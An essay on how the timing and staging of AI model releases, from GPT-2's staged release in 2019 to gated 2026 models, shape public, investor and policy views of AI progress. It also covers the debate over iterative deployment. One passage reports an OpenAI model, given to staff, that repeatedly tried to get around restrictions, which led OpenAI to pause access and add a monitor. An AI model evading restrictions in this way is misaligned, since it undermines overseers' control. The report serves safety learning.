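# How the timing and staging of AI model releases shape views of AI progress

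## What a model release shows and how its effects can be measured

A company releases an AI model when it makes the model available for outsiders to use. Most releases in this history are of large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and that developers then train further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. A handful of companies build the most capable ones, called frontier models: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among others in China. These companies rarely release a model on the day it finishes training, because they first test it, decide who may use it and pick a date. An announcement, in which a company publishes a model's results, can accompany the release, come months before it, or be made with no plan to release the model at all.

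Releases are the main way outsiders learn how capable AI has become, so the timing of a company's releases can affect how fast AI seems to advance, how urgent it seems to legislators and how hard rivals compete. Measuring how large those effects have been, from GPT-2's release in 2019 to the end of 2026, is harder than it seems.

### Internal ability, released ability and outside belief

It is easy to confuse three quantities: internal ability, which is what the best model inside a company can do; released ability, which is what the best model available to outsiders can do; and outside belief, which is what people beyond the company think AI can do. Releasing a new best model immediately raises released ability but doesn't change internal ability, because the company already had the model. The effect on outside belief depends on the model itself and on its publicity, price and ease of use.

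Internal ability is the hardest of these to see. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report describing "Model 2", which appeared stronger than its top model, Mythos 5. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported that staff used both models heavily for coding and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release Model 2. Anthropic was also less sure of its own assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Three months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who described internal models at both companies as far more powerful than anything on sale. Unnamed insiders would be weak evidence on their own, but some of the results were already public. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased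 version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 150-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. That announcement could change views of AI progress even though the released models were no more capable than before.

The public-internal gap, the difference between internal and released ability, can be measured in calendar time or in capability. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, points out that these measures diverge when progress speeds up, because a delay of the same number of months then hides a larger difference in ability. Patel also expects the delay to lengthen. The forecasts in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lean the same way, though the sample is small. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research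 internal, and a fifth expected public deployment.

The abilities of released models also overstate what most people experience. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release from access, meaning the money, hardware and skill needed to use what a company has made available. Meta let anyone download Llama 3.1 405B, but running it at its original precision took at least $300,000 of graphics processors. The problem is milder for cheap products. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had been on the market for almost a year. Yet many people who judged AI by their own experience that summer were judging an older kind of model. Fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users had been using a reasoning model on a given day, according to figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recorded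 by Willison (2025). Within days of the launch, that share rose to 7%, and the share among Plus subscribers rose from 7% to 24%.

### What a company can choose

A company's most obvious choice is when to release a model. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities, Axios reported. A company also chooses who gets access. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it picked the organisations that could use the model, and outside researchers had to use public models instead, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). A company can also publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run it on their own machines, as DeepSeek did with R1. Finally, a company chooses how to publicise a model. At the GPT-5 launch, Altman compared using it to "talking to a PhD-level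 expert in any topic", Fortune (2025) reported.

Model names can mislead a casual observer about progress. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards and Claude Mythos 5 separately, and covered both in one technical report (a "system card"). On hacking tests, Mythos 5 scored far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8, which Anthropic attributed to filters that detect such requests and send them to the older model. Someone who tried Fable 5, the public model, on a security problem would have seen almost no progress.

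The size of the step between releases interacts with the date, and here some arithmetic helps. The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025), 152 for Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) and 161 for Mythos Preview (7 April 2026). Mythos Preview came 61 days after Opus 4.6, so the pace of the last step was

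$$\frac{161-152}{61}\times 365 \approx 54 \text{ points a year.}$$

The pace measured from Opus 4.5, 134 days earlier, is about 44 points a year. Anthropic's earlier pace, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was about 16. The scores are slightly imprecise because they come from a chart in the system card, but the pace would be sensitive to dates even with exact scores. If Anthropic had published the same result for the same model two months later, the pace of the last step would have been roughly 27 points a year, half the actual figure.

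The range of access options has a standard description. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranges them from closed to open in six levels:

1. Fully closed: only the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Google's image generator Imagen was closed but public knowledge.
2. Gradual or staged: the developer releases the system in steps, as OpenAI did with four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months.
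3. Hosted: outsiders type into a service that runs on the developer's servers, such as ChatGPT.
4. Cloud or API access: outsiders' own software can call the model, as with the original GPT-3.
5. Downloadable: outsiders can obtain the weights, though not necessarily the training data.
6. Fully open: outsiders can obtain every component, data included, as with the BLOOM language model.

Staged release doesn't quite fit this scale, since it describes a schedule more than a kind of access. GPT-2, for example, had a staged release and ended up downloadable. Gating, which means selecting who gets access, can apply at several levels, and Mythos Preview was a gated release. The developer's control also has limits. Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion before releasing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026)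 criticises leaving access decisions to developers and proposes that regulators administer the tiers instead.

Eight releases mark the main turns between 2019 and 2026.

| Model | Developer | Date | Form of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February to November 2019 | Staged, in four sizes |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 30 November 2022 | Free hosted service |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | Hosted for subscribers; API by waiting list |
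| o1 | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 (preview version) | Hosted and API; weights closed |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | Downloadable weights; low-priced API |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | Hosted for all ChatGPT users, free ones included |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April 2026 | Selected organisations only |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Mid-2026 (on sale by 16 July) | Public, with safeguards |

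### Who can observe what

The public sees products and headlines, and policymakers also see whatever companies disclose to them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that people learn what a system can do when it is released or soon after, but outsiders cannot tell whether companies test internal systems in the same way. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) concludes that the EU's AI Act probably covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exemption for scientific research, but finds the scope ambiguous. Legislators may therefore know much more about a released model than about the newer one a company is using internally.

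Investors watch costs and sales, and they can take days to react to a model release. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026).

Rival companies can query a public model and compare it with their own. They can also train on its answers, a technique called distillation, and one interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected companies to sell only weaker versions partly for that reason. Rivals cannot easily see how much a competitor gains from a model it has kept back. In a September 2026 post quoted in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote that Astra had probably been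 the company's "biggest competitive advantage" before general release, and that it had brought some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux had a product to promote, so he may have overstated the six-month gain.

A rival state sees what the public sees and can run any model whose weights are public. It may also steal models, a danger that AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* raises about internal models in particular. Even from a bare announcement, such a government learns that somebody has reached a given capability.

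### Why the effect of a release is hard to isolate

The effect of a release is the difference between what happened after the company released the model and what would have happened if it had held the model back.

The first difficulty is that releases usually bring real gains in ability. If opinion shifts after a launch, people may be responding to what the technology can now do, which another company might soon have shown them anyway. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by four months on average, or 8 points on its index. If a rival would have followed that quickly, the main effect of a release is that beliefs change a few months earlier. The effect lasts only if something hard to undo happens in those months, such as a new law or a large investment.

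Comparing reactions to two models of similar ability can sometimes help separate the effect of ability from other causes. DeepSeek R1 roughly equalled o1 in mathematical and scientific reasoning, and *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag between o1's preview version and R1 at 4.3 months. Different reactions to the two models would be hard to attribute to ability alone. But R1 was also much cheaper, openly downloadable and Chinese, so the comparison narrows the possible causes but can't identify which one was responsible.

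Other news also makes a release's effect harder to measure. Taboga compares the market reaction to R1 with the reaction to Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Both reactions came during earnings season, and the later one coincided with a wider fall in chip shares and a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Because such events can hide a release's effect as well as inflate it, Taboga does not treat the observed market falls even as upper limits on the releases' effects.

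Releases also collide with each other. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studies US bond yields around 47 releases between late 2022 and August 2025. That is about one every three weeks, while the study's window, 15 trading days either side of each release, lasts six. An average day therefore falls inside two windows. Björkegren handles the overlap with a regression:

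$$\Delta y_t=\mu+\sum_{i=1}^{47}\sum_{s=-15}^{15}\alpha_s\,\mathbb{1}[t=t_i+s]+\varepsilon_t$$

Here $\Delta y_t$ is the change in the yield on day $t$, $\mu$ is the ordinary daily trend, $t_i$ is the date of release $i$, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals one when day $t$ lies $s$ trading days from a release, and $\alpha_s$ is the average extra movement on such days. Summing the $\alpha_s$ gives the total extra movement around a typical release. A day near two releases counts towards both, which is correct only if their effects add together.

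Reading that total as an effect of the releases takes a stronger assumption, that their dates are random with respect to everything else that moves yields. I find no reason to grant that freely

Companies respond to one another's releases. Taboga records that US developers answered Kimi K3 with a quick run of product releases. The measured effect also depends on which releases are included. Bond yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the median closed release and rose by about as much around the median open-weight one, so the pooled figure is close to zero. Forecasts of when AI will match humans in general ability shifted similarly around both kinds, so the changes in yields were probably not a simple response to technical progress.

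### What would count as evidence

Polls taken before and after a release help measure its effect if their field dates are known and close together. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,500 Swiss residents in January and February 2022 and asked a similar sample the same questions in July and August 2023. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" in decision-making rose from 23% to 30%. ChatGPT, Stable Diffusion and GPT-4 all came out in the 17 months between the two waves, so the rise is associated with the generative AI boom as a whole and can't be attributed to any one release.

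A release in the middle of a survey's fieldwork allows a much sharper test, because people who answered just before it can be compared with people who answered just after. *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, by Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, sets out the conditions for this comparison. The two groups must be alike apart from their interview dates, and they won't be if busy or reluctant people tend to answer late. Nothing else in those days may have changed the answers. The event should also come as a surprise, which model launches often do not. For example, a prediction market on which week GPT-5 would be released began to move on 3 August 2025, four days before the launch.

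Price moves over a few days are a suitable measure of investors' beliefs, though the same caution about leaks applies. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares two groups of shares, those that tend to rise when AI use grows and those that do not. In the five trading days after 29 releases by leading developers, the AI-exposed shares outperformed the others by 1.7%, or by 0.9% after adjustment for standard risk factors, though the smaller figure is only weakly significant. Part of the movement came before the release date. Over the whole sample, the exposed shares earned 0.60% a week more than the others, and they still earned 0.34% more in weeks without a leading developer's release. Investors evidently also learn about AI between launches, which a study of launch days alone will miss.

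The best evidence of a release's effect on policy is a sequence of dated drafts. Suppose a bill has no clause on general-purpose models a month before a release and gains one a month after. This is consistent with the release having prompted the change, but the drafters may have been planning it for a year. Minutes, consultation papers and officials' own accounts can help to show whether they were. An official's statement at the time that a particular model prompted a particular amendment is strong evidence. It is more reliable than a recollection years later that a famous launch "changed everything", because people can easily credit a vivid event with a decision that had several causes.

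## GPT-2 in 2019: releasing a language model in stages

OpenAI, then a small San Francisco laboratory, announced its language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but declined to release the full version. It had trained the model on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and could continue a prompt coherently for a page or more. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed the uses that worried OpenAI: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore published a technical paper and a much smaller model, and withheld the full model's weights, its training code and its dataset.

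OpenAI got a reasonable passage from the full GPT-2 model about half the time on topics that were common in the training data, such as Brexit, and less often on technical subjects. The model sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI had picked the published samples by hand. It thought they were fairly representative, but most outsiders had no way to check.

OpenAI expected the secrecy to be temporary because, it acknowledged, some researchers could already reproduce the work. It hoped to limit who did so first while the field discussed what to publish. It called the decision an experiment, promised to discuss it publicly again in six months, and urged governments to monitor AI's capabilities and effects more systematically.

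### The four stages

OpenAI first used the term "staged release" in its account in May 2019, in an update to the February post. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes this as a revision of the earlier decision to withhold the model. OpenAI would now publish larger and larger versions, leaving time after each to study its effects, and would meanwhile share the biggest versions privately with chosen researchers. It released the third size on 20 August and the last on 5 November, 264 days after the February announcement.

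| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples from all four sizes, a basic detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | Six-month report, a model-sharing agreement |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% | A stronger detector |

(OpenAI at first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million.)

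In May OpenAI also listed the factors it considered before each release: how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how much human work this still took, how soon other groups were likely to publish something similar, evidence of misuse, demand for beneficial uses, and expert advice. It set no thresholds, so nobody outside the company could have said in advance which finding would stop the next release. In August OpenAI came a little closer to stating a condition, writing that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change its plan to publish the full model.

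By November 2019, other groups had released larger language models, so withholding the full version of GPT-2 had little remaining value as a precaution. OpenAI said it was finishing the sequence mainly to give the field a "test case" of a complete staged release.

### What the research between stages found

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, which OpenAI published in August 2019 and revised in November, combines the company's research with that of its outside partners and recommends how developers might coordinate on future releases. Four institutions analysed the 774-million-parameter model and the full model, which was then unreleased. Cornell University studied how readers respond to machine-written disinformation, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined use by extremists, and the University of Oregon built probes for bias. The University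 of Texas at Austin tested whether detectors still worked after someone had fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on specialised text).

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell asked people whether they found news articles credible. In one group, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had generated the samples and periodically selected some to show, imitating how a disinformation operation might work. The 72% therefore reflects human selection as well as GPT-2's writing, and unselected output would presumably have done worse.

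In a later Cornell survey, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 on a ten-point credibility scale, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Each step roughly doubled the number of parameters, and the gain per doubling fell from about 0.58 points to 0.19. OpenAI said this small final gain made it more inclined to release the full model.

That inference is reasonable, but it raises a problem for staged release. If readers found the half-size model's text nearly as believable as the full model's, OpenAI had already taken most of this risk in August. Staging by size protects people only if the models still held back are much more dangerous than those already out. The survey measured only how believable readers found the text. A larger model might still have saved propagandists work by producing fewer unusable drafts, and OpenAI had listed the amount of human work among its considerations.

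Detection looked harder. In August OpenAI reported that automated methods reached accuracies in the low to mid-90s, and that fine-tuning the language model lowered them. The detector it published in November caught about 95% of the full model's text. OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99%, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose that 1% of a million posts are machine-written, and that a detector catches 95% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. The share of flagged posts that are really machine-written is then

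$$\frac{0.95\times 10{,}000}{0.95\times 10{,}000+0.05\times 990{,}000}\approx 16\%.$$

Five of every six flags would be false. This assumes a 5% false-alarm rate for illustration, because OpenAI's headline figure covers only the share of machine-generated text that its detector caught. If the false-alarm and miss rates both fell to 0.1%, about 91% of flags would be correct. OpenAI concluded that platforms would have to combine detectors with human judgement and metadata, such as information about the account that posted a text.

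The Middlebury researchers showed that misuse was possible by fine-tuning versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and generating synthetic propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, documentation or actual cases. Meanwhile, developers had built a code-completion tool and a public website for trying the model.

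OpenAI may have missed some misuse, because anyone could run the published weights on a private machine where the company would see nothing, and it conceded that it could not know of every threat. Its search also ended when the full model came out, so it largely covered a model half the size. The search therefore gives only indirect evidence about what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February.

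### How long the delay lasted

Copying GPT-2 did not require a large laboratory or much experience. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained a version with 1.5 billion parameters in about a week. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy promised to publish it on 1 July 2019 unless somebody gave a convincing reason not to, but later decided against publishing. *Addendum*, Leahy's follow-up post, describes the copy's performance as significantly worse than the original's.

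Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no background in language modelling, had more success replicating GPT-2. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Google provided about $50,000 worth of computing. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, reports that their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most test sets. They published the weights. They had tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions, without success, in the same months that OpenAI was working to coordinate publication across the field.

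The students' copy must have appeared between 20 and 29 August, because the students mention OpenAI's 20 August release in their post and MIT Technology Review quoted Cohen about the copy on 29 August. A model of GPT-2's full size and roughly its quality was therefore public about 27 weeks after the February announcement, and some ten weeks before OpenAI released the full GPT-2 itself.

This delay overstates how hard the model was to copy. By 20 August OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and it knew of no public release at full size. Several groups could therefore have ended the delay sooner but chose not to. Much of the delay depended on other people's restraint, and it ended as soon as two people capable of replicating the model disagreed with the policy.

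The delay also restricted some people more than others. AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, concludes that a malicious actor with enough skill and computing power could have done what the students did. A government running a disinformation campaign could easily have found $50,000, but a casual spammer probably would not have bothered. Staging kept the full model from casual spammers for half a year, though OpenAI had more reason to worry about governments running such campaigns.

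Falling training costs also limited what delaying the release could achieve. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, estimates that GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000 to train and that matching it in January 2026 cost about $73, which means the cost fell by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year. At that average rate, the cost of copying the model would have fallen by almost half during a nine-month delay.

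The leak of Stable Diffusion's weights in August 2022, 12 days into hosted access, shows a different weakness. Hosting alone would not have exposed the weights, but Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* also invited researchers to apply for them. Somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan, and users made pornographic fakes of celebrities, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, which dates the incident to 17 August. Willison's *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022) records that the public release came on 22 August, so the leak made the weights available only days earlier than the company had planned.

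OpenAI released the smaller versions of GPT-2 to the public first, so a leak of the 124-million-parameter version would have revealed nothing new. It shared the larger versions with a few partners and drew up a legal agreement for doing so. Stability AI instead staged its release by audience, giving early applicants the same weights that everyone would later receive. Once many people have the final weights, a single recipient who is careless or unwilling to follow the schedule can end it by leaking them.

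### Publicity stunt or rehearsal

Many AI researchers disliked the February decision. Some called the warnings overblown or disingenuous and suspected a publicity stunt (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). One AI publication printed an open letter asking OpenAI to release the model. OpenAI had added to the frustration by giving selected news outlets a demonstration version while most researchers had only the smallest model.

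Cohen objected on more practical grounds, arguing that withholding GPT-2 delayed defensive research more than it delayed copying, because large language models were the best available tools for spotting text from similar models. OpenAI later partly adopted this view. When it published the full weights in November, it said it was doing so to help people detect GPT-2's output, although it noted that the accompanying detector would also help adversaries evade detection.

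Defenders of the staged release mostly conceded that GPT-2 was easy to copy, but valued the exercise as practice for later, more dangerous models. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society body to which OpenAI belonged, told MIT Technology Review that the experiment had exposed many subtle problems in deciding what to publish. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, argued that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter article from the time, also gave staging qualified support. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, didn't think this particular staged release was very useful but saw some value in the precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual process but questioned the fanfare around it.

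I find the case for a rehearsal stronger because the delay did little harm. Researchers waited less than nine months for a model they could partly study from the start, and students could rebuild it in the meantime. But the rehearsal was useful only if people behaved differently afterwards.

There is good reason to think that the episode affected press coverage, but there is no measurement of how much. MIT Technology Review wrote that OpenAI had "catapulted itself into the public eye" in February, when the public could download only the smallest model. OpenAI drew attention by announcing GPT-2 while refusing to release the full model, and readers could take the refusal itself as a sign of how powerful the model was. Nobody seems to have compared this coverage with that of the larger models other groups released that autumn. Without that comparison, one can't say how much of the attention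 GPT-2 would have received through an ordinary release.

The evidence on other laboratories is better, because several acted within months and some referred to GPT-2. In May, Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, built a conversational demonstration on GPT-2, discussed the ethics of releasing it and withheld its large version. The developers of Grover also withheld their largest models. In August, AI21 Labs released only the 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, saying that this matched the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. These examples come from OpenAI's timeline, and OpenAI had an interest in showing that others followed its approach. Even so, AI21's stated reason is hard to explain unless GPT-2's release influenced its decision.

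Whether the influence lasted is much less clear. Solaiman's chart of later releases shows developers restricting access to language models more often after GPT-2, especially the large companies with the most powerful models, but GPT-2's release did not necessarily cause this. Models were becoming more expensive to train and more valuable to sell, and either would give a company reason to withhold its weights. OpenAI also eventually released GPT-2's weights to everyone, whereas companies that sold access to their later models could withhold the weights indefinitely.

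I find no law that the episode changed. OpenAI testified in Congress in June 2019 about synthetic media, including machine-written text, which brought GPT-2 to legislators' attention. But the public was already worried about faked images and video, and no dated draft or official's statement connects GPT-2 to a particular bill. In February, OpenAI had made the modest request that governments measure AI's progress and spread. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) discusses an essay in which Clark, by then at Anthropic, still supported that request but warned against using imagined future harms to justify giving governments powers that they would be slow to return. Clark also observed that one can be right about where a technology is heading and still badly misjudge when it will get there.

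### The argument over GPT-2 in 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described a change in the company's thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across cognitive tasks. OpenAI wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, and that someone who expects a jump will treat today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It gave its withholding of GPT-2 as the example. The company now expected gradual progress and preferred to learn by releasing models, a policy it calls iterative deployment.

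Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He denied that any of the 2019 reasoning had depended on AGI arriving suddenly. He said OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, which was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, and that many security experts had thanked it for its caution. Nolan reports that Brundage worried more that if OpenAI remembered GPT-2 as a false alarm, anyone who wanted to delay a future model might need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

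The blogger thezvi argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that people would learn the wrong lesson if they concluded that OpenAI looked silly in 2019 without working out exactly why its decision was a mistake. A precaution against an uncertain harm can be sensible even if the harm never happens. Whether OpenAI's was sensible depends on what it could have known in February 2019, before anyone had surveyed readers or searched for misuse.

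The 2019 documents support Brundage's account of the motive. In its announcement, OpenAI discussed how people might use GPT-2 itself for fake news, impersonation and spam, and did not forecast how AGI would arrive. The documents fit less well with the claim that the release was incremental from the start. In February, OpenAI published a small model and promised a review, but it did not announce a schedule for releasing the larger models until May.

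## The case for iterative deployment and its critics

OpenAI, the main advocate of iterative deployment, wants both society and developers to learn from each model before a stronger one arrives. The policy rests on four claims: real use reveals faults that testing misses, institutions adapt better to small steps than to large ones, releases make the public and policymakers pay attention, and feedback from use improves safety methods. One can accept some claims and reject others, and the quality of the evidence for them varies widely.

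### How the policy developed

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for doing this instead of publishing the weights. Sales would pay for research, small firms could use a model too expensive for them to run, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it, which it could not do with GPT-2. The company started with a private test group, reviewed customers' applications before they went live, and expected to learn from the experience how to deploy later systems.

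By February 2023, iterative deployment had become part of OpenAI's plan for the arrival of AGI. *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition was better than a sudden one because it gave people and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and pass regulation. OpenAI added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so a company needed a "tight feedback loop" more than a detailed plan. It also wrote that it would significantly change its approach if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for instance because releases were helping malicious users or accelerating an unsafe race, but it didn't say how it would measure these effects.

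Altman defended iterative deployment in March 2024 by saying that "AI and surprise don't go together" (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*). At Stanford that April, he said that OpenAI would not be a good neighbour if it built AGI "in a basement" while the world went along blindfolded, but added that iterative deployment might one day stop being a good strategy (Stanford eCorner's *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?* (2024)). He also predicted that more capable models would need more granular deployment (Stanford eCorner's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024)).

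In its March 2025 safety statement, OpenAI described some of those finer steps. If a model became too risky for general release, the company might test it in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release only tools that the AI had developed. The policy still had defenders at OpenAI in January 2026. That month, Ziad Reslan, who works on product policy there, discussed the policy's rationale and whether it had always worked as intended on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Reslan, 2026).

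### Faults that tests miss

Real use will reveal more than testing if users do things that testers don't think of and the company can see them. The first failures must also be mild enough to learn from. Suppose that a fault appears once in a million conversations. Testers who run 100,000 conversations then have only a

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}\approx 10\%$$

chance of seeing it. Ten million conversations with the public would almost certainly expose the fault, but it would occur about ten times on the way. That is a cheap lesson if the fault is a rude reply, and a very expensive one if it helps somebody build a weapon.

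OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 is good evidence that testers miss things. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company reported stopping hundreds of actors who tried to misuse the model, some in ways it hadn't anticipated or hadn't expected to be so common. It had prepared for political disinformation but also found spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies. It had capped the length of generated text because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study then found that the caps had little effect on violations of its rules, and OpenAI came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk.

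OpenAI was assessing its own policy, but it had little to gain from inventing these misjudgements. It is less clear how much of this learning required a wide release, since OpenAI ran its pilots with a small number of customers and restricted access to GPT-3 for most of the period.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which the company gave some of its own staff a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model repeatedly tried to get around restrictions in ways that the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. OpenAI counted this as a success for iterative deployment. The case does show that using a model reveals problems that tests miss, but OpenAI learned this without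 releasing the model outside the company.

The condition that failures be mild is also becoming harder to meet. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* attributed the safety of earlier releases partly to the models' limitations, which kept them from posing severe risks in areas such as biology and hacking even without safeguards. OpenAI expected that to change soon. Its good record up to then therefore came from a period when mistakes did relatively little harm, and is a poor guide to how much harm mistakes with stronger models would do.

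### Small steps and surprise

Gradual releases can help institutions only if people notice each step and have time to respond before the next. ChatGPT's launch suggests that people may not notice. Sam Altman told the journalist Connie Loizos in January 2023 that OpenAI had offered the underlying model through its API for about ten months before the launch (*Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*). He had thought enough people had tried the model to make ChatGPT predictable, and he "genuinely felt somewhat confused" when it surprised them.

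A small technical step greatly changed what ordinary people could experience. Altman later told the podcaster Lex Fridman that ChatGPT's interface, and the training that made it helpful, did more to shift people's beliefs than the underlying model did. If so, a company can't control how much it surprises people just by keeping the differences between its models small. Fridman, who follows the field closely, said that progress still seemed to come in leaps. Altman conceded that OpenAI was "somehow missing the mark" and wondered whether it should release models even more iteratively.

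Shorter steps would require more testing, because each new model has to be tested. OpenAI acknowledged in the *Preparedness Framework* that more frequent deployments require evaluations that can keep up. Institutions also have trouble keeping up. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law won't necessarily do better with eight small releases in that time than with two large ones.

In November 2025, more than five years after the API opened, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* called the gap between how most people used AI and what it could do "immense". The company wrote that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search. Years of releases had therefore not kept public understanding level with AI's abilities. The gap might have been wider without those releases, but no similar society met the same technology all at once, so there is no comparison group.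 In 2023, Altman gave Covid as an example of society adjusting to massive changes faster than he would have guessed. This weakens the case for small steps, though he still preferred them given the economic impact that OpenAI expected.

### Attention, and whether OpenAI sought it

For releases to usefully alert people, using a model has to convince those who weren't moved by papers and warnings, and early enough for their attention to matter. Altman told Fridman that ChatGPT was the moment when much of the world "went from not believing to believing". *Briefly how I've updated since ChatGPT* records a similar impression from someone worried about AI's risks, who found the public much more receptive than expected. Both are impressions, and we can't tell from them what people would have believed if OpenAI had waited.

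People who follow AI safety have argued online about whether OpenAI should have held ChatGPT back and launched it together with GPT-4, 104 days later. Supporters think this would have slowed rivals by a few months without reducing public attention, because the bigger jump would have impressed people more. Opponents reply that it would have delayed public awareness of AI progress by just as long, and that OpenAI would have had to ration GPT-4 at first, so most people would have formed their views from the weaker model anyway.

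The disagreement exposes a tension in OpenAI's case between helping people adapt and getting their attention. A release that doesn't surprise people is also less likely to alarm them, so the small steps that make adaptation easier may attract less attention. Altman wanted both. He credited the strategy with getting the world "to pay attention to the progress" and described its goal as the opposite of "shock updates". Small steps can do both if people notice steady progress and act on it, but the release that changed the most minds was one that surprised people.

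In the same debates, one sceptic asked whether anyone at OpenAI had ever said it released models to wake the public up to AI, and suspected that this was a rationalisation after the fact. Another participant replied by quoting *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The dates of OpenAI's statements help to settle whether the reason came after the releases.

| Date | Occasion | What OpenAI said about informing others |
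|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 announcement | Governments should monitor AI more systematically |
| June 2020 | API launch | It would share lessons with users and the wider community; no mention of alerting policymakers |
| March 2022 | *Lessons learned* | First-hand use is invaluable for understanding what models can do |
| January 2023 | Altman's interview with Loizos | Policymakers should become familiar with the technology very early |
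| February 2023 | *Planning for AGI and beyond* | Policymakers need time to understand AI and regulate it |
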